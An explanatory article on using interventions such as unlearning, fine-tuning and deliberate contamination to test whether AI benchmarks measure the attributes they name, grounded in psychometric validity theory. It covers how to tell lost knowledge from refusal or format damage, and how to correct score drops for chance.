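# Changing a model's attributes to test whether a benchmark measures them

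## Why change an attribute in order to test a measure

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence models. Most benchmarks are named after an attribute their makers want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning, coding skill, knowledge of law or honesty. The name amounts to a claim that the benchmark measures that attribute. If one model scores higher than another on a biology benchmark, people assume it knows more biology, and they rely partly on that assumption when they choose a model for a laboratory or decide how tightly to restrict one.

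Language models allow an unusually direct check on claims about what a benchmark measures. Suppose a model correctly answers 800 of the 1,000 four-option questions in a biology benchmark. A researcher then tries to remove much of the model's knowledge of biology through further training, and asks the same questions again. If the benchmark measures knowledge of biology, the score should drop. If the researcher had targeted maritime law instead, the score should have stayed roughly the same.

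An attribute is the property that a test's makers want to measure, in this case knowledge of biology. A measure is a test together with its scoring rule, so a benchmark is a measure that researchers apply to models. An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to a subject to see what else changes.

The result of this experiment can be hard to interpret. If the score falls to 520, the model may have lost knowledge of biology, or the extra training may have damaged its reading or its habit of answering with a single letter. If the score stays at 800, the training may have removed nothing, or the model may be able to pick the right options without much biology, from clues in their wording. Deciding between these explanations requires some view of what it means for a test to measure an attribute, which psychologists have argued about for roughly a century.

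### Models, scores and guessing

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that an automatic procedure gradually adjusts during training until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The weights then stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular input, so they differ from question to question. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights again.

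A researcher who wants a model with less biology knowledge can change an existing model's weights, through fine-tuning or other editing methods, or alter its activations while it runs and leave the weights unchanged. The slowest and most expensive option is to train a new model from scratch on text without the biology.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, 80 percent in the example. Chance level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, 25 percent with four options. A model with no biology knowledge left should therefore get about 250 of the 1,000 questions right. A score far below 250 would be suspicious, since a model has to recognise the right options to avoid them so consistently. The standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 14, so a guesser will usually score between 223 and 277.

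Chance level also affects how large a drop looks. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, a model that knows a fraction k of the answers to four-option questions scores k + (1 − k)/4. Under this crude assumption, an accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to k of about 73 percent, and 52 percent to k of 36 percent. The score has fallen by about a third, but the model has lost about half of what it knew. Real models have partial knowledge and can rule out one or two options, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

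### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Psychologists call a test valid when it measures what it purports to measure, a common definition that Truman Kelley gave in 1927. They agree on little beyond that. According to *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013), test developers before the 1940s cared mostly about prediction and generally counted a test as valid for any outcome it predicted. This works tolerably when there is an outcome worth predicting, such as success in a job, but it doesn't help with anxiety or intelligence, which have no trusted outcome to compare the test with.

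*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses those cases. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct gets its meaning from what the paper calls a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. On this view, we say what anxiety is by setting out the laws in which it occurs. A construct is thus a theoretical concept of an attribute, and it comes with claims about which things should go together.

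Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose further studies find that X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aims or value-orientation. A theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations, while the academic ambition explanation does not. Cronbach and Meehl would then be substantially confident that X measures anxiety proneness, though they treated such confidence as a matter of degree, open to revision as the network of theory and findings grows.

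When a prediction fails, they wrote, the investigator can conclude that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the experiment was a poor test of it. With language models, any of the three could explain a biology score that does not fall as predicted.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "a principle for making inferences," not a test. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane built on this idea. In 1989, Messick defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. Kane asks test users to lay out an interpretive argument, the chain of inferences from scores to a conclusion or decision, and to check each link with logic and data.

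Hathcoat gives the example of twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If a teacher uses them only to see what students learned in one course, fairly simple evidence may be enough, such as a check that the questions match the course's objectives. More ambitious interpretations of the same scores need much stronger evidence. This also applies to the biology benchmark. On Messick's and Kane's view, the same 1,000 answers may support the modest inference that one model answers more textbook questions than another, but not the far bolder inference that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

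Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected most of this in *The concept of validity*. They called a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. On this account, validity is a fact about the test and the world that doesn't depend on anyone having evidence for it. Borsboom (2017) makes the argument more fully in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He separates validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the work people do to find out whether a test is valid, and he thinks Messick's definition conflates the two.

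Borsboom has two objections to the older accounts. First, psychology has never had networks tight enough to fix the meaning of its terms. If intelligence is whatever goes up with general knowledge and down with criminal behaviour, too many things fit the description. Second, Messick allowed that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality, and Borsboom does not see how a test could measure one of those. Someone who holds that a questionnaire measures attitudes to nuclear energy can hardly deny that those attitudes exist. Whether language models have attributes in this demanding sense is a separate dispute.

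### What the causal account asks an experimenter to do

Borsboom argues mainly against the idea that validity is a matter of correlation. He points out that the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning correlate almost perfectly, because both depend on the size of the electrical discharge and its distance from the observer. Yet measuring one is not measuring the other. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height.

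Changing an attribute can quickly show whether a measure responds to it. If we screen off a flash that accompanies a sound, the sound meter's reading stays the same. If a grown man eats heavily for a year, the reading on the scales goes up while his height stays the same, so the scales respond to weight. Suppose the score is S = f(A, U), where A is the attribute and U is everything else that affects the score. The causal claim is that f depends on A, meaning that f(a, U) and f(a′, U) differ for at least one pair of values a and a′ while U stays fixed. An experiment can establish this by changing A while holding U fixed, but a correlation between A and S across many subjects cannot, because U usually varies along with A.

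Benchmarks are especially prone to the problem of a U that varies with A. Training a larger model on more text tends to improve it at nearly everything, so scores in biology, law and arithmetic rise together from one generation of models to the next. A biology benchmark will therefore correlate well with other evidence of biology knowledge, even if it mostly tests careful reading. The only way to tell which of the two it measures is to change a model's knowledge of biology without changing how well it reads.

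If a score stays flat as the researcher changes A, that counts against the causal claim only over the range of A the researcher covered. A model could lose a good deal of advanced biology knowledge and still answer easy questions. The definition also requires less than most benchmark users want. If biology knowledge adds three points to a score and test-taking skill adds fifty, the score still depends causally on biology knowledge. Borsboom accepts this and leaves the quality of measurement to the technical literature on test statistics, but someone choosing between two models mostly needs to know how well the benchmark measures the attribute.

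Borsboom and his co-authors did not make intervention part of the definition of validity. In his thesis, Borsboom notes that interventions are sometimes impossible, and that the causal relation may hold even then. He and his colleagues wanted validation research to study the processes by which the attribute affects the score. A successful intervention shows that the attribute affects the score, but not how.

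Support for intervention is older than the causal definition. Cronbach and Meehl discuss giving people the same test twice, and write that a retest is more powerful after an experimental intervention than after whatever happened to occur in between. Much of their interest was in exposing weak tests. If a personality score swings widely when the instructions change from telling the truth to making a good impression on an employer, the score is weak evidence of how the person typically behaves.

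Coaching is a subtler case, and the argument about it comes from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves the pupil's intellectual work at school, the test has responded to what it is meant to measure. If only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The same two interpretations are possible when fine-tuning on practice questions raises a model's benchmark score, and choosing between them requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

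They also describe interventions whose results support a test. To support the idea that people remember unfinished tasks better when their pride is at stake, an investigator can try to make people feel that their pride is at stake in some tasks and not in others, then compare what they recall. They also report a finding by Stanley Porteus, who had devised a maze test. Patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on the maze but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and Porteus argued that his maze was therefore the better measure of planfulness.

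We want the same kind of argument for models, in which one score changes and another stays the same. But the inference holds only if the operations did reduce planfulness. If the maze results are the only evidence that they did, the argument is circular, so it also needs independent evidence that the surgery changed the attribute.

On Messick's and Kane's views, an intervention also gives evidence for or against a link in the validity argument, so a researcher need not choose among the accounts of validity before running one. The experiment bears directly on the definition of validity only in Borsboom and colleagues' account.

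### Experiments on tests for people

In *Experimental test validation*, Krumm, Huffmeier and Lievens (2017) observe that the vast majority of validation studies in psychology rely on correlations, although more researchers now accept that they should ask whether variations in the attribute lead to variations in the scores. Existing experimental strategies manipulate the attribute, such as pride or memory. Krumm and colleagues add a complementary strategy that manipulates parts of the test that its users consider essential to how it works. They illustrate it with tests of personality, situational judgment, emotional intelligence and reading comprehension.

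To manipulate reading comprehension, a researcher would have to make people better or worse at understanding what they read, for example by teaching them for some months. Manipulating a reading test is much easier, since the researcher could just remove the passage and keep the questions. If people still answer most of them correctly, the test largely measures general knowledge or the use of hints in the answer options. If scores fall sharply, the passage matters, though people who have it might still be matching words between passage and question without understanding much. Removing the passage cannot show by itself that a change in reading ability changes the score, since nobody's reading ability has changed.

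*Experimental validation strategies for heterogeneous computer-based assessment items* applies a similar idea to tests of computer skills, whose items differ so much that no single task feature applies to all of them. It proposes writing variants of the items. In the change-approach, researchers alter a feature of the task and check whether this affects the demands the item makes on the skill. In the eliminate-approach, they check whether the score represents the skill the test targets. Both approaches are easy to apply to benchmarks. For example, a researcher can delete the question and show a model only the four answer options.

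*The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) cautions against reading too much into experimental differences. It discusses the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can, and faster sorting under some pairings than others supposedly reveals a hidden racial preference. Psychologists present the test as a measure of how individuals differ. Borsboom objects that the main evidence for its validity was a set of differences between average results under different experimental conditions, with no formal model connecting these to differences between individuals.

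People use benchmarks mainly to rank different models, but an experiment on a single model shows only that its score responds when its knowledge changes. Two companies' models may score differently for other reasons, such as how they handle the question format or whether they have encountered the questions before. Attributing the difference in scores to knowledge requires the further assumption that the causes at work inside one model also produce the differences between models.

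### Models as experimental subjects

In some respects, researchers can run better-controlled experiments on language models than on people. A researcher can copy a model's weights exactly, intervene on one copy and keep the other as a control. With people, the best available method is to assign them at random to two groups, which makes the groups alike on average, but only approximately. With two copies of a model, the U in the formula is identical before the intervention, so any difference afterwards comes from the intervention or from randomness in how the model picks its words, which the researcher can usually switch off.

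Testing a model also removes practice effects. A person who takes the same test twice remembers some of it. As Borsboom recalls, classical test theory, the statistical framework behind most textbook treatments of measurement, deals with this by defining a person's true score as the average over a long run of imagined repetitions of the test, with the person brainwashed between them. For a model this is ordinary procedure, because answering a question does not change its weights. As long as nobody feeds its earlier answers back in, it starts the thousandth repetition in the same state as the first.

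Researchers who have a model's weights can also read and overwrite any of its activations, and with some models they can inspect the training text. Borsboom and colleagues wanted validation to trace the processes that lead from attribute to score. In a model, researchers can observe those processes, even where nobody can interpret them yet. Ethics committees don't prevent researchers from changing a model's attributes. With people, Porteus had to rely on patients who had undergone surgery, and no one could remove a student's knowledge of biology to test an exam.

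Models make worse subjects in other ways. A thousand copies of one model are still one subject, so a result from them is weak evidence about models that other developers trained differently. A model may also have practiced long before the experiment, because benchmark questions circulate on the internet and a model that saw them in training can give the right letters from memory. Many of the strongest models are available only as a paid service, and outside researchers cannot access their weights.

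The largest difficulty is changing only the intended attribute. Teachers know roughly what a term of biology lessons does to a pupil, and they do not expect it to worsen the pupil's spelling. In a model, the same weights serve many abilities, so a change aimed at biology can also affect reading, reasoning or willingness to answer. Philosophers of science call this a fat-handed intervention. Researchers also know much less about which abilities tend to go together in models than psychologists have learned about humans from decades of test results. If a researcher removes a model's knowledge of virology, it is not obvious how much general biology should go with it, or whether a loss in chemistry would count as a side effect or as part of the same knowledge.

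## Stating the prediction: attribute, expression and test pathway

In the formula S = f(A, U), U stands for everything besides the attribute that affects a score. To predict how an intervention will change the score, a researcher has to separate the parts of U. One part is expression, which is whether and how a model shows an attribute in its answers, as distinct from having it. For example, a model may know a fact but not show it because its developer trained it to decline questions on that topic. Another part is the test pathway, which is everything about the form of the test that affects the score, such as the answer format, the wording and any options a model can rule out by guesswork. A model may know a fact, try to answer and still lose the point because of the test's form.

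The causal diagram is short:

```
Attribute → Expression → Score ← Test pathway
```

Each arrow means that a change on one side can cause a change on the other. Knowledge of biology affects the score only through what the model expresses, while the test pathway affects the score without involving biology. Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity requires only that the route from attribute to score exists.

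Van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2023), in *A causal theory of error scores*, similarly treat the score on each item of a psychological test as the joint result of the attribute and many causes specific to that item. Some of these causes differ between people, such as familiarity with a word in the question, and others vary between occasions, such as a distracting noise. Both kinds have counterparts in language models. One model may have encountered an unusual abbreviation far more often than another, and a single model may answer differently when the options are reordered.

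Most benchmarks have a test pathway that needs checking. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. They found that 40 percent used multiple-choice questions at least in part, and that 21 percent required a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. They advise benchmark makers to test such format skills separately and to allow retries.

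### What an ideal intervention requires

On the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y if a suitable intervention on X would change Y. An ideal intervention is surgical, meaning that any change in Y comes about through the change in X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a drug that does nothing, although patients who take it recover faster because of a placebo effect. Changing who takes the drug changes recovery, but the drug does not cause recovery.

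Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set out four conditions for this. Let X be a model's knowledge of biology, Y its benchmark score and I the intervention.

1. I alone determines the value of X. After the intervention, the model's knowledge of biology depends on what the researcher did and no longer on its original training.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Training that removes biology must not also teach the model to refuse, or to favour the letter D.
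3. Nothing that affects Y by another route also brings about I. Suppose a researcher removes biology only from small models, which also read less well, and compares them with large ones. Model size then influences both the choice of models for the intervention and the score.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from X to Y. The model still reads, follows instructions and picks letters as well as before.

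The third condition takes almost no effort to meet when the researcher compares two copies of one model. The others are hard to meet. Eronen (2020) argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* that interventions on people's mental states are usually fat-handed and also "soft", because they shift the target without fully fixing its value. Fine-tuning has both faults, and how much biology knowledge it removes depends on what the model knew before.

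A soft intervention can still show that a score depends on an attribute, since the causal claim needs only some change in A. But the researcher then has to find out how much of the knowledge the training removed, using evidence independent of the benchmark under test. This is called a manipulation check. Woodward's conditions use causal notions to define causation, but they don't presuppose what the experiment should establish, because a researcher can learn from the check that the training reduced biology knowledge without assuming anything about how that knowledge affects the benchmark.

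Eronen adds that psychologists can rarely measure well enough to tell how fat-handed an intervention was. This is somewhat easier with models, because a researcher can give the altered copy thousands of other questions. However, each of those tests has its own test pathway.

An unchanged score can also be misleading. In the encyclopedia's example, X affects Y directly and also through a third variable, and the two effects cancel exactly, so no intervention on X changes Y. An intervention with two effects can produce the same result. If training removes enough biology knowledge to lower the score by 60 points, but also gives the model enough practice at answering with a single letter to raise it by 60, the score stays the same.

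Changing an attribute is also ambiguous when its components have different effects. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses an example from Spirtes and Scheines, total cholesterol, which is largely the sum of LDL and HDL. These have different relations to heart disease, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which one goes up. "Remove biology knowledge" is ambiguous in the same way. A researcher could remove most of a model's botany knowledge or most of its virology knowledge, and the two changes would have very different effects on its score on a benchmark full of virology questions.

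### Three ways to lose 280 points

In the running example, a model's score on 1,000 four-option biology questions fell from 800 to 520. An intervention on any of the three causes in the diagram could have caused this drop.

If the training removed knowledge, the model lost about half of what it knew, assuming that it either knows an answer or guesses.

If the training taught the model to decline biology questions, the model may know as much as it did before. Suppose it refuses 350 questions, which score zero, and still answers 80 percent of the other 650 correctly, which is 520 correct answers.

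If the training disturbed how the model turns an answer into a letter, the model may still know just as much and be willing to answer. Suppose it now gives a random letter on 509 questions. It would get about 127 of those right by luck and about 393 of the remaining 491 right by knowledge, again for a total of 520.

Readers cannot tell from a method's name which of these happened. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word, lists methods that lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble a model's internal representations or train it to refuse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it, and notes that suppression can act on the input, the activations or the final choice of words.

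In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. On one question, the original model correctly chose B. After training with NPO, which makes the model's earlier responses to the unwanted material less likely, it chose D. After training with RMU, which pushes the model's activations on that material towards a random vector, it also chose D, so the answer to this question doesn't distinguish the two methods.

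NPO had pushed the probabilities of all four letters down to similarly low values, so its D came from a general collapse. RMU had kept a fairly ordinary pattern of probabilities but changed which letter had the highest. When the copies were asked the same question without having to choose a letter, the NPO copy repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU copy wrote a grammatical fragment that didn't answer the question.

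### Measurements that tell the three apart

The table gives the results to expect if an intervention had one of the three effects and no other.

| Measurement | Knowledge removed | Model trained to decline | Letter-picking disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark itself | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Open-ended questions on the same facts | Wrong or vague answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
| Multiple choice with refusal ruled out | Stays low | Recovers | Stays low |
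| Same questions, scored on the text of the options instead of their letters | Stays low | Recovers, at least in part | Recovers |
| Multiple choice with the answer supplied in the prompt | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| Adjacent topics in the same format | Little change | Little change | Falls about as much |
| Recovery test: brief training on some of the facts, then questions on the others | Stays low | Recovers | Recovers if the training includes practice with letters |

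No single row is decisive. Open-ended questions avoid the problem of a disturbed letter choice, but a model that can no longer write coherent text also fails them. Fan and colleagues measured how often a free-form response contained the correct answer, using a separate model to judge whether one text implies another. The original model's responses did so 70 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent after RMU and 2 percent after NPO, although the two altered copies scored almost the same on multiple choice, 27 and 28 percent. Given the meaningless strings, part of NPO's lower figure probably reflects damage to writing rather than more thorough forgetting. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested instruction-following and school arithmetic in free-form answers, where methods like NPO did much worse than RMU.

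Ruling out refusal means comparing only the four answer options and taking the one the model rates highest. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that take images and text and had learned facts about invented people. Before any unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly on 61.67 percent of questions about the people it was supposed to forget. Steering, which pushes the model's activations towards refusal while it runs, did well on surface measures. With refusal ruled out, however, the steered model still chose correctly 45.83 percent of the time, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that steering mostly changed the model's expression.

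Their own method trains the model to admit ignorance and, separately, lowers the probability of the words that make up the answer. It cut accuracy to 5 percent, or 15.83 percent with refusal ruled out. They then removed one part of the training at a time. With refusal ruled out, accuracy was 50 percent without the part aimed at the answer's words. It was 58.33 percent without the part aimed at refusals, close to where the model started. The part aimed at the answer's words, which they call the knowledge channel, therefore had little effect on its own on which option the model chose. A researcher cannot tell from the purpose of the training which cause an intervention changed.

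Chen and colleagues also guard against the model learning to always rank the correct option last. Such a model would not have forgotten the answer, since anyone who knew the pattern could recover it. After training, the correct option's average rank among the four went from 1.47 to 2.63, compared with 2.5 for a random order. The best fixed rule for exploiting the ranking would have found the right answer 30 percent of the time, which they could not distinguish from chance.

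They also began the model's response with the correct answer, and accuracy was only 1.67 percent. They take this as a sign that no knowledge was left to extract. But the result fits at least as well with a model that has learned to avoid or decline the answer, because a model that merely lacked a fact should be able to use it once someone supplies it.

Adjacent topics are useful because damage to the model's habit of picking answer letters should show up in every subject. But refusal can spread too. When Chen and colleagues left out the training that protects the model's other knowledge, the model refused every question about the people it was supposed to remember.

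The order of the options is easy to vary. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) takes ten four-option questions and puts the options in all 24 possible orders, which makes 240 versions. The model answered 227 correctly before unlearning and 114 afterwards. A new preference for one letter is an unlikely explanation, because a model that always gave the same letter would get exactly a quarter of the 240 right, and accuracy fell wherever the correct option was placed. However, a model that had become erratic at matching letters to options would produce the same result, and ten questions is a very small sample.

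The scoring rule is also part of the test pathway. A researcher can take the model's answer to be the letter it gives the highest probability, or the option whose full text has the highest probability averaged over its words. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares the two rules on an unlearned model after some further fine-tuning. The model returned to its original accuracy when scored by letter but did not recover to a similar degree when scored by text. The two rules would therefore lead to contradictory conclusions about whether the knowledge was still there.

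The probabilities also help when training has obscured a fact with false ones instead of removing it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes questions that offer the true answer, one false answer that the unlearning data taught the model, and other false answers that the data did not teach. It measures the entropy of the model's choice, H = −Σ P ln P, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. With four options, a model that gives each the same probability has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that splits its probability evenly between the true answer and the taught false one has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Both might get few questions right, but only the second has kept some knowledge of the fact.

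### Correcting a drop for chance

To compare falls across tests, we need a measure that allows for guessing. The chance-corrected drop is

drop = (before − after) / (before − chance).

The chance-corrected drop is 0 if the score has not changed and 1 if it has fallen to chance. The know-or-guess formula for accuracy, k + (1 − k)/4, equals 0.25 + 0.75k. When this is substituted into the drop, the 0.25 and 0.75 cancel, leaving (k before − k after) / k before, which is the fraction of its knowledge that the model has lost.

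Suppose a researcher tries to remove a model's knowledge of virology, then tests the model on three sets of four-option questions. The target questions cover virology, the adjacent questions cover other parts of biology, and the general questions cover unrelated subjects. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Questions | Before | After | Raw drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
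| Target | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |
| Adjacent | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.22 |
| General | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.35 = 0.06 |

The model has lost three quarters of its demonstrable knowledge of virology and more than a fifth of its demonstrable knowledge of the rest of biology. The researcher should work out beforehand how much virology the adjacent questions involve, because that determines whether the loss of 0.22 on them is a side effect.

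The measure does not distinguish the three causes. In the running example, the fall from 0.80 to 0.52 gives 0.51 whether the model lost knowledge, refused 350 questions or gave random letters on 509. Guessing can produce a drop above 1 only by bad luck. The fall from 61.67 to 5 percent that Chen and colleagues report gives 1.55, which suggests refusal or avoidance in addition to any forgetting.

The measure also becomes unstable when the first score is near chance. A fall from 0.30 to 0.27 gives a drop of 0.6, though the model got only three more questions in a hundred wrong. Small tests make the measure imprecise even when scores are higher. If each set has 200 questions and the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard errors of the three drops in the table are about 0.09, 0.10 and 0.14. The target drop of 0.75 is clearly different from zero, but the adjacent drop of 0.22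 is only about two standard errors away. Bean and colleagues found that just 16 percent of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Writing the prediction in advance

Almost any result can seem to support a benchmark if the researcher decides what to expect after seeing it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt a four-step procedure from psychological testing that helps to prevent this. The researcher defines the inference to draw from the scores, states the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Their paper, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, illustrates the last step with ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When other researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, models did 11 to 14 percent worse, but their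 ranking stayed the same. The scores are therefore stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be wrong.

For an experiment that changes an attribute, the written prediction needs these parts:

1. **The attribute and the claim.** "Factual knowledge of virology at undergraduate level" is better than "biology". The claim should also state whether it concerns changes within one model or differences between models. In Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the second does not imply the first, because a model of differences between people does not describe causes within any one of them. Weinberger, whose argument Borsboom (2015) discusses, holds that a real cause must make a difference to at least one individual. With a language model a researcher can check this directly.
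2. **The target measure.** This is the benchmark under test, with its scoring rule, including what happens to refusals.
3. **The manipulation check.** It might be a set of short-answer virology questions that someone else wrote. The researcher should use it, and not the benchmark, to decide how long to train. Stopping when the benchmark score has fallen far enough would favour any copy whose score fell for the wrong reasons.
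4. **Convergent predictions.** These are claims that other measures of the same attribute will move with the benchmark, for example a second virology test in a different format.
5. **Discriminant predictions.** These are claims that measures of other attributes will stay where they were. They should include a test in the same letter format on an unrelated subject, and a reading test.
6. **Direction and size.** If the short-answer questions show that the model has lost about 70 percent of its virology, the know-or-guess assumption predicts a drop of about 0.7 on the benchmark. The researcher might allow anything from 0.5 to 0.9, and set limits of 0.3 for adjacent questions and 0.1 for general ones.
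7. **The result that would count against the benchmark.** This has to be a result that could actually happen.

Under those limits, the invented results of 0.75, 0.22 and 0.06 fit the prediction. If the short-answer questions showed the same 70 percent loss but the benchmark score fell only from 0.65 to 0.60, the drop would be 0.13. That would count against the benchmark, because the most likely explanation would be that a model can answer many of the questions without knowing much virology. A drop of 0.75 on all three sets would mean the training had damaged something that every test depends on, so the experiment would show little about the benchmark.

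## Raising an attribute by fine-tuning

Developers mostly fine-tune a model to make it better at something, so an obvious experiment is to teach a model more biology and see whether its biology score goes up. But fine-tuning can easily raise the score without teaching any biology. Suppose a researcher makes three copies of the model that answered 800 of 1,000 biology questions correctly. The textbook copy trains on biology textbooks, and the leaked copy trains on the benchmark's own questions and answers. The format copy trains on multiple-choice questions about geography and law, so it gets better at comparing four options and replying with a single letter. All three might then score 880.

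Only the copy fine-tuned on the textbook has gained biology knowledge. The copy fine-tuned on leaked test questions has memorised answers, and the copy fine-tuned on the test's format has become better at handling that format. The researcher can tell the three apart by testing them on other questions.

| Copy | Original questions, reworded | New biology questions, same format | Open-ended biology questions | Neighbouring subjects, same format |
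|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Rises as much | Rises as much | Rises | Rises a little, where subjects overlap |
| Leaked | Rises less or not at all | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Format | Rises as much | Rises as much | Little change | Rises as much |

Rewording the questions identifies only the leaked copy. To tell the textbook copy from the format copy, the researcher needs open-ended questions or questions on other subjects.

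Real training material rarely affects only the attribute it is meant to raise. Training on benchmark questions can teach a model their format as well as the facts, and a large collection of textbooks may include some of the benchmark's questions. Researchers have even raised a model's biology score by training it on false biology documents, which is unlikely to have taught it correct biology.

### Putting benchmark questions into the training data

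Test questions often get into a model's training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. Several teams have recently contaminated models on purpose so that they know the amount of contamination.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, from scratch on web text. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 problems and solutions in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, to this text. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to MATH scores, but at around 100 copies scores were nearly perfect. None of this gain carried over to problems with the same numbers and new wording, or to problems with the same wording and new numbers. Accuracy on these was 0.04 percent or lower for every number of copies reported.

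Models this small cannot solve competition problems, so the training had no mathematical skill to build on. The experiment shows that a model can get a nearly perfect score without the attribute. It is weaker evidence about a capable model, which might learn something from the solutions as well as memorising them.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They randomly assigned each test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training text, so the questions that never appeared are a fair comparison group. In models trained on 100 billion tokens (mostly words or parts of words), a single appearance raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Accuracy on the unseen questions rose little or not at all, and it fell slightly on WinoGrande, a test of which of two things a sentence refers to.

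Results on WinoGrande also show that memorised answers can depend closely on format. Wei and colleagues inserted some of its questions as completed sentences and others as multiple choice. When they tested the questions inserted as multiple choice in completed-sentence form, accuracy fell as the number of insertions rose.

Fine-tuning a capable model gives more complicated results. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights and published training data. They split each benchmark in half, trained on one half, and tested on the original questions from both. Some of the training used exact copies of the questions, and the rest used what they call semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words.

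| Benchmark | Training material | Gain on the half used for training | Gain on the unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact copies or semantic duplicates | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | Exact copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 2 points | 7 points |

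At least half of the gain from training on exact copies carried over to questions the model had not trained on, so the model had not purely memorised the answers. But scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. Better scores on new questions from the same benchmark are therefore not enough to show that an attribute has risen.

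Their related benchmarks were not ideal, as they acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on the detective stories they paired with MuSR, where guessing gives about 24, so that test could barely show an improvement. They also paired the logic puzzles with science questions. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the step-by-step reasoning in the training examples, so part of the gain may come from copying a better way of setting out an answer. Gains were larger when a better model wrote the reasoning, which fits this explanation.

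Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of benchmark questions. Training with synthetic duplicates at even that low rate raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Training on text that resembled the questions but didn't pose the same problem hardly changed the MuSR score.

Training on benchmark questions can also raise scores on some tests left out of the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models, some of which the developers openly contaminated. They continued training a model with 8 billion weights on a mix of ordinary text and benchmark test questions. It scored 62.1 percent on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, compared with 43.4 percent for a clean version. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions kept out of the mix, accuracy was up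 to 17 points higher. Scores on two other tests outside the mix, StoryCloze and ANLI, barely changed.

The CareQA gain has at least two possible causes. The model may have learned some medicine from the leaked questions, since MMLU includes medical subjects, or it may just have had a lot of practice with exam questions. Asking the CareQA questions without answer options would help to distinguish them. The developers also found that when benchmark data made up more than 75 percent of the mix, scores collapsed if the prompt's format differed even slightly from the training format.

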